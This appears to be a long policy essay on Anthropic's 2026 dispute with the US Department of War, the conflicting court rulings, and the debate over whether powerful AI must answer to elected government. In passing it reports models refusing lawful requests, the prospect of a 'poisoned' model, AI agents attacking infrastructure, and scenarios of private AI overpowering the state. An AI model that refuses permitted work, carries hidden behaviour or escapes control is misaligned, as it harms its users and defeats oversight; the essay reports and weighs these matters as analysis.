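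The usual division between the two views does not hold for the Obernolte-Trahan draft, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer several competing regulators because they see a danger in putting one in charge of everything, and this counts against removing the states. Amodei also wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, in a passage that Zvi quotes with approval, but his reason is urgency.

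None of the measures in the table promotes open models. Some people suspect Anthropic of wanting them banned, but the company says it has never advocated a ban, according to Willison. The stronger measures that both sides support have not become federal law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders want a bill on the dangers of AI when their party takes control of Congress in January, but they may face resistance from the White House. In May, Narayanan and Kapoor found no concrete federal action on transparency, auditing or protection for safety researchers. The closest they found to action on resilience was a letter from members of Congress urging the government to coordinate its work on cyber risks.

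## The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War

The Trump administration had already used existing law against Anthropic before the export controls of June 2026. In March, the Department of War excluded the company from its supply chain because Anthropic would not let the military use its model, Claude, for all lawful purposes. Two federal courts have since ruled on the exclusion under different statutes and reached opposite results.

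### The contract and the two exclusions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the history, most of which the government did not dispute. The department's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it for top-secret work. In July 2025 the department awarded the company a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to deploy its AI across the military.

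Anthropic supplied military users with Claude Gov, a set of models built for national security work, under a looser usage policy than the one for ordinary customers. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It prohibited only a few things, among them mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human involvement. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits. It could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and it could not alter a model or switch it off once the department had it.

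In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. In January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into all the department's contracts for AI services.

Amodei explained the two exclusions in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that legislators had written surveillance law before AI changed what was possible. According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the department's spokesman said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate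 without human involvement. If so, the dispute was less about the military's plans than about who would set the limits. A clause allowing all lawful uses protects people only as well as the law does, and Anthropic thought the law was out of date.

### The ultimatum and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that the company is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

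Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the department wanted. He had also offered several times to help the department move to another supplier.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency, on his social media platform, to stop using Anthropic's technology, allowing six months for agencies such as the Department of War to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the department. In a staff memo published by the news site The Information, Amodei dismissed the "safety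 layer" that OpenAI and the department had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater". Amodei runs a rival company, and his description does not establish what OpenAI had accepted or refused.

Michael completed a four-page risk assessment afterwards, on Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. Anthropic received the notices on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close here". Later that week the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all department systems within 180 days.

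### Two statutes

Hegseth relied on two laws that let officials exclude a supplier from sensitive government work. Both require officials to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The laws define a supply-chain risk differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
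| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, in Washington |
| Outcome | Anthropic won on 27 August 2026 | The department won by two votes to one on 25 September 2026 |

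Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. It needed two because the 2018 act sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit, as Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*. Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case.

### The ruling in California

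Judge Lin held that Anthropic did not meet the definition in section 3252. Congress wrote it to deal with covert acts, such as a supplier hiding malicious code in a component, but Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and argued for them in negotiations. Michael had written that the company was seeking an "operational veto" and that this alone made it a supply-chain risk. In Lin's view, asking questions or bargaining stubbornly does not make a supplier an adversary of the United States.

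She also found that the risk assessment rested on a misunderstanding of the technology. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic's undisputed evidence was that a deployed model doesn't change, that the company has no access to it, and that the department and its cloud providers test any new model before it replaces the old one. The government's lawyers then dropped Michael's claim and argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future model. They conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque, and their only objection specific to Anthropic was that the department no longer trusted it.

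The department had also skipped steps meant to catch such mistakes. Its own rules require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael did so instead, while he was negotiating the contract. Lin found no evidence that officials had considered milder measures, such as ending the contract.

She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand, in breach of the Fifth. Much of the evidence of retaliation came from Michael's memo, which listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk level had risen. Anthropic lost its argument that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. The ruling also left the department free to use ordinary means to stop buying Claude.

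### The ruling in Washington

The D.C. Circuit's majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, decided the case largely on the meaning of one word. Anthropic's later petition, as The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* quotes it, says that they read "manipulate" as to "arrange, operate, or control". Their reasoning then runs as follows:

1. Section 4713 covers the risk that any person may manipulate the design or operation of a product the government uses, whatever that person's motive.
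2. Anthropic shapes what Claude will and won't do through training.
3. It could use training to enforce the limits in its contracts.
4. A military system that depended on Claude might therefore fail when people needed it.

According to MeriTalk, Katsas wrote that the department could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". The judges noted that Claude had refused requests from researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had apparently suggested its terms ruled out a particular overseas operation.

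Lin had considered what appear to be the same incidents and gave them little weight. The refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had raised a question about the operation with another supplier, and Amodei later confirmed to the department that the company had no objection. This is weak evidence that Claude Gov would refuse a lawful order. But the majority asked only whether the department's concern was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains.

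The two courts also seem to disagree about whether Anthropic can enforce its restrictions. Lin wrote that the company had no technical means of doing so, while Katsas thought it could do so through training. Both can be right, because Anthropic can't change a model it has delivered but decides how to train the next one. The department can test that model before using it, but no set of tests covers every situation. The majority's concern therefore has some basis, but it applies equally to suppliers that accept "all lawful uses", because their models may also refuse a task or fail at it for reasons nobody intended.

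#### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson applied a common rule for reading statutes. When a list of specific acts ends in a general phrase, judges often take the phrase to cover only acts of the same kind. Sabotage and malicious tampering are hostile, so in her view "otherwise manipulate" means manipulation that is subversive or deceptive. The majority's reading makes the word "maliciously" almost redundant, because a supplier that added an unwanted function with no ill intent would fall outside the part of the definition that requires malice but still be covered by "manipulate".

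The majority had a reasonable reply. The National Law Review reports that the judges did not think "manipulate", which appears twice in the definition, always implies bad intent. Congress also wrote "any person" in section 4713, where the older law has "an adversary". The D.C. Circuit could therefore accept Lin's conclusion that Anthropic had no hostile motive and still rule against the company.

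Henderson's stronger argument is that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat". According to the National Law Review, the government could apply the majority's reasoning to any software company that can cut off a customer for not paying, or that sends out updates. The requirement to consider less intrusive measures ought to limit this power, but the majority applied it leniently, letting Hegseth make a "clean break" because reviewing each use of Claude separately would have been slow, costly and uncertain.

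The majority also excused the department's failure to give Anthropic the advance notice that the 2018 act normally requires. The judges called this a harmless error, reasoning that a response from Anthropic would not have changed Hegseth's mind. Miller (2026) reports in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* that the department reconsidered the designation in June and upheld it, which gives the judges' view some support. But by then officials were defending the decision in two courts and had little reason to admit a mistake. A reply from Anthropic in March could at least have corrected Michael's error about how the technology works.

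#### Speech or contract

The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. The D.C. Circuit found that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and noted that officials had not punished the company during its years of public advocacy on AI safety. Lin concluded that officials would not have taken these measures if Anthropic had refused quietly.

Hegseth's ultimatum supports the D.C. Circuit's ruling, because he demanded a contract clause and did not ask Anthropic to keep quiet. But a quarrel over military contracts doesn't explain why the federal housing finance agency had to stop using Claude, or why Hegseth tried to stop defence contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers conceded that he had no legal authority for that ban. Lin considered these wider measures, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion under section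 4713. The two rulings therefore conflict less than their results suggest, although they remain hard to reconcile on the government's motive.

### Further review

Both rulings stand for now. Lin's permanent injunction blocks the government-wide ban and the section 3252 designation, while the exclusion under section 4713 remains in force, according to a later article in the National Law Review. Civilian agencies can buy Claude. Defence contractors can use it for other customers, but the department can bar them from using it in their work for the military.

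On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). That is hard to reconcile with the court's statement in April that the petition raised "novel and difficult questions" (NTD, *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).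 The court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

### The picture of AI behind each case

The department's case was mainly about whether it could rely on a supplier. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, puts it in those terms, objecting to the uncertainty created when a vendor "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Michael's most telling example was a December 2025 meeting at which, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two exclusions. An officer would object to the same arrangement in a contract for fuel or ammunition, so the objection doesn't depend on any theory of AI.

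Michael made one argument specific to AI, which was that Claude is a "black box" that might contain hidden biases. Engineers can indeed inspect a lorry more thoroughly than a language model. But his argument is about the limits of testing today's models. Someone who expects AI to remain a normal technology would agree with it, and might conclude that the military should depend less on such models, whoever makes them.

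Excluding Anthropic would have been a strange response if officials had thought of AI as an exceptional source of power, because it deprived the military of a leading system and left the company free to keep building better ones. Hegseth told Amodei that the department "had many other vendors to choose from", which suggests he considered Anthropic replaceable. His threat to use the Defense Production Act implied the opposite, but he didn't carry it out.

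The government's later conduct fits the AGI-serious view better than anything the department's lawyers argued. In April, after Anthropic announced its more capable Mythos model, senior White House officials discussed working with the company, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun to use the model. Officials seem to have wanted Anthropic's technology more as it became more powerful. Their interest also undermines the claim that Anthropic was too dangerous to deal with.

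Anthropic's two exclusions rest on different views of AI. The company objected to autonomous weapons because they were, as Amodei put it in his February statement, "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". Narayanan and Kapoor could have made much the same objection, which should weaken as models become more reliable. The danger of mass surveillance, by contrast, grows as models improve. Amodei feared that AI would give a government power over its citizens that existing law does not restrain, and in a January essay he warned of "AI-enabled totalitarianism". This danger still doesn't depend on AGI, because a model that is merely good at reading and sorting records could help officials watch millions of people. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves count mass surveillance among the dangers of a normal technology.

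Neither court needed a view on AGI. Lin would have had to answer the same questions about retaliation, notice and the meaning of "adversary" if Anthropic had sold accounting software, and the D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" covers such software too. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the exclusion, it described the case as one about "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. But it was deferring to the military in wartime, not relying on a forecast of what AI would become.

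A belief that AGI was close could still have affected how the judges weighed the facts, though it wouldn't clearly have favoured either side. It would have made a supplier's refusal more alarming, but also made it more important for the government to use the technology within limits. Both statutes deal with suppliers the government wants to keep out. They offer little help when the government believes it can't do without a company's system, which is the situation Hegseth had in mind when he raised the Defense Production Act.

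## Whether very powerful AI must answer to the elected government

The courts could decide Anthropic's two cases without asking how powerful AI might become, but several commentators thought this was the real question. They argued that if AI will give its owner the sort of power that nuclear weapons give a state, a private company can't expect to keep the final say over how the state uses it. Ben Thompson, Noah Smith and Palmer Luckey all concluded in early 2026 that the company had to give way, but for different reasons. Thompson predicted what governments would do, Smith described what a state needs in order to govern at all, and Luckey focused on who has the right to decide.

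### Why a company might have to give way

Ben Thompson writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, and is not the Thompson who wrote *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. He set out his argument in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, which appeared in March 2026, just after the United States had attacked Iran. He calls international law "fake" because nobody has the power to enforce it against a strong state. The United States could bomb Iran, but it could not do the same to North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. In January Amodei had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and Thompson asks what follows if we take that comparison literally. His argument has four steps:

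1. AI may become as powerful as nuclear weapons, or more so.
2. Power of that kind limits what even the strongest state can do.
3. No state will tolerate a company that holds such power and claims independence from it.
4. The company must therefore leave decisions about the use of its AI to Congress and the president, or the government will destroy it or remove its chief executive.

Thompson says current models do not rival the US military. His conclusion depends on AI heading towards that level of power, and he observes that Amodei has argued more loudly than anyone that it is. He does not want the government to destroy Anthropic.

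In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, Smith, an economist, argues that the state needs a monopoly on force, because a state that a private militia could defeat can no longer make laws or protect anyone. He says this is why Americans may own guns but not nuclear bombs, or tanks with working main guns. One nuclear bomb would not defeat the US military, but the military could not stop its owner from destroying a city. If a single company controlled an obedient superintelligence, Smith writes, its chief executive would be "the Emperor of Earth", and if several companies had one each, their leaders would be warlords. He argues that AI companies can submit to the state or try to replace it, with "no third option", and he advises Amodei, whom he considers a friend, to submit.

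Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, asks in a post quoted by Thompson whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. He points out that somebody has to interpret any limit in a contract. If a supplier allows autonomous weapons only for defence, somebody must decide whether an aircraft carrier off a hostile coast is defending anything. Whoever decides is making military policy, and voters can't remove a chief executive. In an interview quoted by Angelo (2026), in *Palmer Luckey says Silicon Valley has the Pentagon all wrong*, he calls the alternative to government control a "corporatocracy". Anduril sells to the same department, so Luckey had a commercial reason to take its side, though his argument may still be right.

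Thompson's and Smith's arguments would apply just as well to a dictatorship, because any government wants to survive. Luckey's argument applies only where people elect their leaders. But it doesn't depend on how powerful AI will become, and he says that AI doesn't change the underlying question, so someone who expects AI to remain a normal technology can agree with him and reject the other two. A person who expects superintelligence soon might accept Smith's argument but distrust every official likely to end up in charge of the superintelligence.

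### How far AI resembles a nuclear weapon

Dean Ball, who drafted much of the Trump administration's AI plan before leaving the White House, called the nuclear analogy "quite poor" on the podcast EconTalk (Hoover Institution, 2026). The host, Russ Roberts, pointed out that the US government built the atomic bomb itself, at Los Alamos, whereas private companies developed AI with private money and sell it for almost every purpose. Thompson accepts this history. According to Ray Data Co's *Technological Scale and Government Control, Paramount/Netflix/Warner Bros* (2026), which summarises a follow-up to his essay, he describes the government as just another customer, but one that will use coercion if its spending power doesn't get it what it wants.

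The history matters because keeping the bomb out of private hands deprived hardly anyone of anything useful, whereas if the government took over the leading AI companies, it would also take over tools that programmers, hospitals and small businesses rely on. Smith makes a similar point about cars. A driver can kill a crowd of people, but governments let the public drive because the economy would suffer badly if they didn't.

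The analogy also blurs the difference between a threat and a refusal. North Korea limits what the United States can do because it could kill a great many people if attacked. Anthropic limited what the Department of War could do by declining to sell its product for two purposes. Such a refusal constrains the buyer only to the extent that it can't get the same thing elsewhere. To constrain the government as North Korea does, Anthropic would need to be able and willing to use its AI against the state. No AI company had threatened to do that.

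A capable model does not by itself give a company much power. The company also needs electricity, chips, banks and staff, and the government can restrict its access to all of them. In 2026 the government had far more leverage over Anthropic than Anthropic had over the government. Thompson notes that Anthropic depends on at least Amazon, Microsoft and Google for cloud hosting, and that all three have contracts with the department.

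Smith's version withstands this better than Thompson's because it has a lower threshold. A company could undermine the state's authority without rivalling the armed forces. Its agents would only need to be able to shut down a city's power and water without the police being able to stop them. The cyberattacks of 2026 make that easier to imagine than a private army, although people did contain the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

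Both writers face a problem of timing. Once a company is strong enough to defy the government, the government can no longer make it submit, so a state that wants to keep control must act before the company has that power. Smith expects states to try to seize control of frontier AI as soon as it looks likely to become a weapon of mass destruction. Forecasters disagree about how likely that is and how soon it could happen, so this argument about the nature of the state depends heavily on a forecast about technology.

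### Whether a prediction is a reason

Robert Wiblin, who presents the 80,000 Hours podcast, grants that Thompson may be right about how powerful governments behave, but objects that behaviour can be predictable without being acceptable (Wiblin, 2026). A shopkeeper may correctly predict that a gang will burn down his shop unless he pays, and he may be wise to pay, but he doesn't owe the gang anything. Birchtree, a technology blog, also points out that Thompson moves from what is predictable to what is acceptable. He begins his essay by claiming that might makes right and ends it by telling Anthropic to align itself with reality.

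Readers have disagreed about which of the two Thompson meant. Gruber (2026) reports that Nilay Patel, who edits The Verge, saw the essay as a "full-throated case for fascism", while Gruber read it as a case against rule by corporations. The text supports both readings to some extent. Thompson says his argument has nothing to do with belief in American democracy, but he also says he shares that belief and wants an elected president and Congress to decide. According to Ray Data Co's summary, he later explained that he meant to analyse, not endorse. In Stratechery's digest for subscribers, Sharp and Thompson (2026) call Anthropic's concerns legitimate but its position "intolerable", which sounds like more than a forecast.

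The value of Thompson's argument as advice depends on its prediction, and the record so far is mixed. By December 2026 Anthropic had neither submitted to the government nor collapsed. It had won one case against the government and lost another, Amodei was still in charge, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. This doesn't refute Thompson, because the stark choice he described was about AI more powerful than any that existed in March. But Anthropic and the government coexisted for most of a year despite their disagreement, while the models improved a great deal.

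#### Why only Anthropic?

Wiblin also doubts that fear of private power explains what the department did. He argues that officials who believed companies were building something like private nuclear weapons would have worried about every such company. They would have made rules to stop careless firms from building such systems or letting China steal the designs, asked Congress for new powers, and tried to keep AI researchers on their side. Instead, the department punished one company over a contract and signed agreements with its competitors OpenAI and xAI. Ball adds that the department had not designated DeepSeek, which he describes as linked to the Chinese military.

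A defender of Thompson could answer that only Anthropic had claimed a say over military operations. Thompson objects to a power structure that is "expressly seeking to assert independence", and a company that accepts every lawful use isn't doing that. But the danger he describes comes from the model, whatever the contract says. OpenAI could accept the government's terms one year and reject them the next, when its models would be stronger.

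OpenAI's agreement makes the contrast even odder. As Ball described it in March, OpenAI relied on technical safeguards rather than contractual limits like Anthropic's, so that its system might detect a request for mass surveillance of Americans and refuse it. If that worked, it would restrain the military more directly than a contract clause, which officials can break and argue about afterwards. A government afraid of losing control to its suppliers should have found OpenAI's agreement more alarming than Anthropic's.

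Thompson's prediction looks more accurate over the rest of the year. Wiblin wrote in March that the government was doing none of the things one would expect. In June it used export controls against two Anthropic models, and OpenAI then had to delay GPT-5.6. In the autumn, the Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reported that Emil Michael, by then also vice chair of a White House task force on AI, had said the government would probably use such controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". Officials increased their control over more than one company as AI became more capable, but they had not obtained a law from Congress, so their behaviour fits Thompson's theory only in part.

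### Elected leaders and unwilling suppliers

Luckey's argument is the hardest of the three to dismiss, and even Ball concedes much of it. Ball imagines a supplier that allows the military to use its models only in wars declared by Congress. American presidents have often fought without a declaration, and politicians have argued for decades about when the Constitution allows it. Such a clause would make an unelected software company a referee in that argument. Ball thinks private firms probably shouldn't set such terms and the military probably shouldn't agree to them.

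Wiblin replies that "believing in democracy" can mean either that soldiers answer to elected leaders or that everybody else must work on whatever those leaders want. The first is part of any democracy, but the second is closer to how China and North Korea treat their companies. The freedom to turn down a government's offer is one thing that sets democracies apart. Luckey conflates the two meanings when he says he will follow the government on whom he can and can't sell to. A law that forbids Anduril to sell missiles to a hostile country restricts what it may do, whereas an order to sell would take away its right to refuse.

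Google used its right to refuse government work in 2018, when it pulled out of Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, after thousands of its employees protested. Luckey says that such refusals would give Silicon Valley executives more power over foreign policy than the president. They would if nobody else could do the work, but the Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers.

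It is also unclear whether the department was speaking for the voters. Gruber observes that Congress took no part in the affair and had not even approved the name "Department of War", which only Congress can make legal. The demand for "any lawful use" came from a memo by the secretary, and no statute required a company to accept it. Wiblin cites a poll by YouGov and *The Economist* in which Americans who wanted AI companies to limit what the military does with their products outnumbered those who would leave the choice to the military by almost two to one. Luckey could fairly reply that people govern through elections and laws, not polls, but that reply also counts against treating one official's contract terms as the will of the people.

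The gap in the law matters most for surveillance. Ball gives the example of a weather app that records where its users are and sells the data. When an intelligence agency buys that data, the law often doesn't regard this as surveillance. Until recently a person had to analyse the records, so agencies did it only for important targets. With AI they could do it for almost everyone. Ball says that a clause allowing all lawful uses in effect lets the administration decide what is lawful until a court stops it.

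Thompson shares the worry and wants Congress to pass new surveillance laws. According to TBPN Digest (2026), which summarises an interview with him, he admits that this is nearly impossible but thinks the only alternative is for a private executive to decide alone. A contract doesn't solve the problem either, because it lets a company and an official settle a question of public policy between themselves. Small Wars Journal, drawing on legal scholars at Lawfare, calls this "regulation by contract" and treats it as a deeper problem than anything Anthropic did.

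Small Wars Journal also accuses Anthropic of inconsistency for supplying AI for the war against Iran while refusing to allow autonomous targeting and domestic spying. That seems unfair, because a company can support a war without supporting every way of fighting it. Ball's criticism is stronger. He says that if the two limits mattered so much, Anthropic should have refused to sell anything for classified work in 2024 until Congress had written those limits into law. That would have kept the company out of policymaking, but it might also have left the military with a supplier that asked for no limits.

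Luckey himself weakened the principle a little when he said, in Axios' *Luckey says Pentagon could have been "more forceful" against Anthropic* (2026), that somebody with better manners could probably have obtained "something equivalent to those policies". If so, a democracy could have accepted the limits, and part of the quarrel was about personalities.

### If AI is a normal technology

If AI is a normal technology, the ordinary rules of buying and selling are a reasonable starting point. A supplier can set terms, a government that dislikes them can buy from somebody else, and the law governs what the government may do with what it buys. Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *Clawed* that defence contracts routinely limit use. For example, a telecommunications company may forbid the use of its system in certain countries, and a manufacturer may certify a fighter jet only for certain conditions.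 In the EconTalk interview he adds that a contract for a missile doesn't include a clause allowing the military to use it for all lawful purposes.

Ball distinguishes technical limits from policy limits. A manufacturer sets a technical limit when it says it hasn't certified a jet above some altitude, and a policy limit when it says pilots may not fly it there. By that standard, Anthropic's exclusion of autonomous weapons was partly technical, while its exclusion of mass surveillance was a policy limit. No law forbids policy limits in defence contracts, and Ball thinks one would be hard to write because the two kinds of limit are so difficult to tell apart. Both the Biden and Trump administrations had accepted Anthropic's terms.

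Ball would deal with a bad contract by cancelling it. The department could have said publicly that it would no longer accept policy limits, and advised its contractors not to accept them from their own suppliers. It could also have added a clause to its procurement rules giving suppliers a fixed time to waive such terms. Anthropic would then have lost only its classified work. Wiblin agrees that ending the contract would have been reasonable. Thompson comes close to agreeing when he writes that one could see replacing Anthropic in the department's systems with an alternative as the way the dispute ought to end.

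Cancelling the contract would also meet most of Luckey's concern, because officers would no longer be using a system that came with a company's conditions. It would not address Smith's concern, because a company about to build a superintelligence would be no less dangerous to the state after losing a customer. Cancellation is therefore the right remedy for a normal technology, but it would not remove the threat from a weapon that could overthrow the government.

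Ball also sees the government's response as an attack on private property. He asks readers to imagine the military demanding to buy every individual's Google search history and calling Google a security risk if it refused. The government would pay, but Google could not set terms or decline to sell. Ball thinks the response could also hurt American companies abroad. Foreign customers are wary of large Chinese technology companies, which they regard as assets of the Chinese military, and American companies have benefited from the contrast. When Ball worked in the White House, he used to tell foreign officials to think of themselves as dealing with Microsoft, not with a government that changes every four years. That is hard to say if the government treats software companies as extensions of itself.

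Ball thinks the designation made the least sense on the administration's own view of AI. He says Trump officials believed that AI had begun to level off in the summer of 2025 and would soon be a commodity, in which case customers could avoid the political risk by buying elsewhere. He also sees only disadvantages if AI is instead improving rapidly, as he believes, because the government would then have made an enemy of the industry about to produce the most powerful technology ever conceived.

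Suppliers still don't have unlimited freedom. Electricity is the standard example of a normal technology, and a power company usually can't cut off a customer because it disapproves of him. Governments can also compel companies to fill urgent defence orders. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* lists use of the Defense Production Act, which allows this, among the threats Anthropic faced. The usual reason for such duties is that the customer has no real alternative, but the Pentagon had several. Claude was the only language model cleared for classified systems when the dispute began, but that wasn't "a fact of physics", as Ball puts it, and other models could be cleared too.

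#### Starlink in wartime

After the Russian invasion of 2022, Ukraine's army came to depend on Starlink, the satellite internet network owned by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, and had no alternative to it. In 2023, Musk said he had turned down an emergency request to extend coverage to Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. He believed the aim was to sink the Russian fleet at anchor, and that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war.

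Musk had a say in a military operation, even though nobody thinks satellite internet rivals the atomic bomb, because no other company could offer a comparable network. Luckey's concern about unelected executives therefore applies to normal technologies too, and it becomes serious when a supplier has no competitors. A reader commenting on Smith's essay disliked Musk "basically conducting foreign policy with Starlink", and thought that if the government needed to nationalise AI, it should do the same with satellites.

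The government bought the service. By June 2023 the Pentagon had a contract with SpaceX to provide Starlink to Ukraine, which gave officials terms they could negotiate and enforce. That supports the normal-technology approach, with two reservations. The case is easier than Anthropic's because Musk had refused a foreign army, not his own government. The contract also came months after the refusal, when the chance to attack had passed. A military that can't wait needs a second supplier, or terms that settle the matter, before a crisis begins.

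The episode also casts doubt on whether officials mainly feared independent private power. xAI, one of the companies that signed with the Pentagon in 2026, is also Musk's company. Officials with that fear would have hesitated to sign with a man who had already used such power in a war.

### From licences to nationalisation

Smith says that states will try to control frontier AI "in some way". Forms of control differ widely in what they take from a company, and people who agree that AI must answer to the government may have different forms in mind.

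| Form of control | What the government can do | What the company keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase by contract | Cancel, and buy elsewhere | Everything except the sale |
| Licence | Block the training or release of a model | Ownership, and the use of approved models |
| Golden share | Veto decisions that threaten public safety | Ownership and daily management |
| Compulsory supply | Order the company to provide its system | Ownership, but not the right to refuse |
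| Government-led project | Direct the research and control access to the models | The role of a contractor |
| Nationalisation | Own and command the systems | Compensation at most |

By the end of November the companies were asking for something like the second of these. Amodei's plan for legislation included a power to halt unsafe models. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, called for shared limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to humans. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", because the makers of small custom models can't absorb the fixed costs that large laboratories can. He may be right about the costs, but a company that asks Congress to let officials stop its research is unlikely to become Smith's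 private emperor.

Wiblin rejects the charge that it is hypocritical to ask for such laws while resisting the Pentagon. A citizen can want a fire chief to have the power to close streets for public safety, he argues, and still object when the chief closes them at random and demands bribes from drivers. Anthropic also took its objection to court, asking one branch of the government to judge another and accepting that it might lose. Smith seems to have left out this option of submitting to the law without submitting to every demand an official makes.

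For a true superintelligence, though, a licence might not satisfy Smith. Officials would decide whether a company may build the system, but the company's executives would still command it after approval. The sovereignty argument concerns who commands the system, so it doesn't require the state to own the company, just as the state doesn't have to own the firms that build its warships. Private contractors run America's nuclear weapons laboratories, while the government owns the weapons and decides who may go near them.

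Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed something similar in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays he published in June 2024. He expected the US government to have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought no startup could protect a superintelligence from Chinese spies, and that leaving a superintelligence under the command of a private chief executive would be reckless. The AI companies would keep their researchers but work for the government roughly as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. He trusted the American system of courts, elections and military command to restrain such power because it had lasted for more than two centuries.

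Aschenbrenner's proposal fits Smith's argument best, and it also depends most on the forecast. If superintelligence is near, putting it under guard and government command addresses the fears of theft and private rule. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, the government will have taken charge of a civilian industry for no good reason and frightened off its foreign customers. A single national project would also be an obvious target for any rival that favoured sabotaging a bid for superintelligence. Ball has much less faith in the institutions Aschenbrenner relied on, and warns against assuming that government control is the same as control by the people.

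#### Taking ownership

People with very different politics have raised the prospect of outright nationalisation. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, told a conference in March that Silicon Valley would bring nationalisation on itself if it took away white-collar jobs and also let down the military (Fortune, 2026). He was making a prediction and a threat. Ackerman (2026), writing from the left, wants nationalisation to happen, and argues in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* that oligarchs can't be left in charge of a weapon of mass destruction.

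Opposition crosses party lines too. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer says that every major technological revolution produces calls for central management or public ownership, always in the name of safety, security or jobs. This pattern is a reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it doesn't show that they are wrong this time. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) mocks Republicans for giving the federal government stakes in private companies after years of calling their opponents socialists.

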